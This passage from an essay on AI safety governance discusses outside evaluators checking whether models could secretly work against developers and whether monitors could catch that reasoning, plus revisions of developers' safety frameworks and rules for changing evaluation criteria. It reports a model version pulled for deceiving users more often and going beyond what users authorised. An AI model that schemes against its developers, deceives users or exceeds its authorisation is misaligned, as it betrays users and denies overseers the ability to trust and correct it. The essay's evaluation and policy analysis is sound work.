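The people with a veto still work for OpenAI. In November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which is to examine whether a model could secretly work against its developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

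1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Evidence against any one of these would weaken the argument that the model is safe, even if the model had excellent scores on other tests. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

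OpenAI has stopped at least one release because of its tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users more often than GPT-6 Astra and went beyond what they had authorised. Comparing a model with its predecessor is one way to answer Adler's question about how bad a score must be to block a launch, but every model in a series could match the one before it and still be unsafe.

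### When developers revise their own frameworks

Companies can revise the safety frameworks they write for themselves. In 2023, OpenAI described its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* as "a living document", and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers may update such policies as they learn more about the risks.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most disputed case. The earlier version that METR quotes paired capability thresholds with required safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

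A defender could say that Anthropic had learned from experience, and that if one developer stops while its rivals continue, less careful companies may build the same dangerous models a few months later. A critic could reply that competition was foreseeable when Anthropic made the pledge, and that a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive. The critic has the better case on this clause. Finding that a capability was less dangerous than expected would have been a reason to change a threshold, but the new exception depends on how close the competitors are, which has no bearing on whether the safeguards work.

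Even so, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, says that Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision the company described as unrelated to any safety incident. But the delay was voluntary, so Anthropic could choose not to pause next time.

The timing of a revision is a useful warning sign. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. A clinical trial researcher who replaced a primary outcome at that stage would look suspicious. However, OpenAI still applied the old threshold to Astra two weeks later. When it publishes the new framework, it could show how Astra and earlier models would rank under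 both versions, much as a product team reruns an old agent on a new evaluation suite.

In December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the $n$ words of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, its perplexity is

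$$\left(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n\right)^{-1/n}$$

If a model assigns three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

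### Rules for changing the rules

Practice in clinical trials and medical devices suggests a compromise between a fixed metric and one that a developer can change at will. People may change the criterion, but they decide beforehand who may change it, what evidence they need and what they must test again. In contract theory terms, this is planned iteration with the terms of renegotiation agreed in advance.

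The team behind the invoice agent could do this on a small scale. It could have agreed at the start that the bookkeeper may add tasks at any time, that the team must then rerun the current version, and that a new version may replace it only if it does better on the enlarged suite and no worse on the original tasks. Version 2 would have met those conditions. If the team had instead promised to release only versions that passed 90% of its suite, it would have had to keep version 1, which passed 78.4% of the enlarged suite, over version 2, which passed 88%. And if it had lowered the threshold to 85% after seeing the score, its manager couldn't have told whether the change was a sensible correction or an excuse.

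Such a plan covers only changes that its writers foresaw. The eye-disease company can plan for a second camera because it knows that clinics buy new cameras, but it can't write a test for a use that no doctor has thought of. The plan needs a default response to any change it doesn't cover. A device manufacturer has to go back to the FDA, and OpenAI's guidelines call for a pause.

A default helps only if someone notices that the plan no longer fits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed but that appeared during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.
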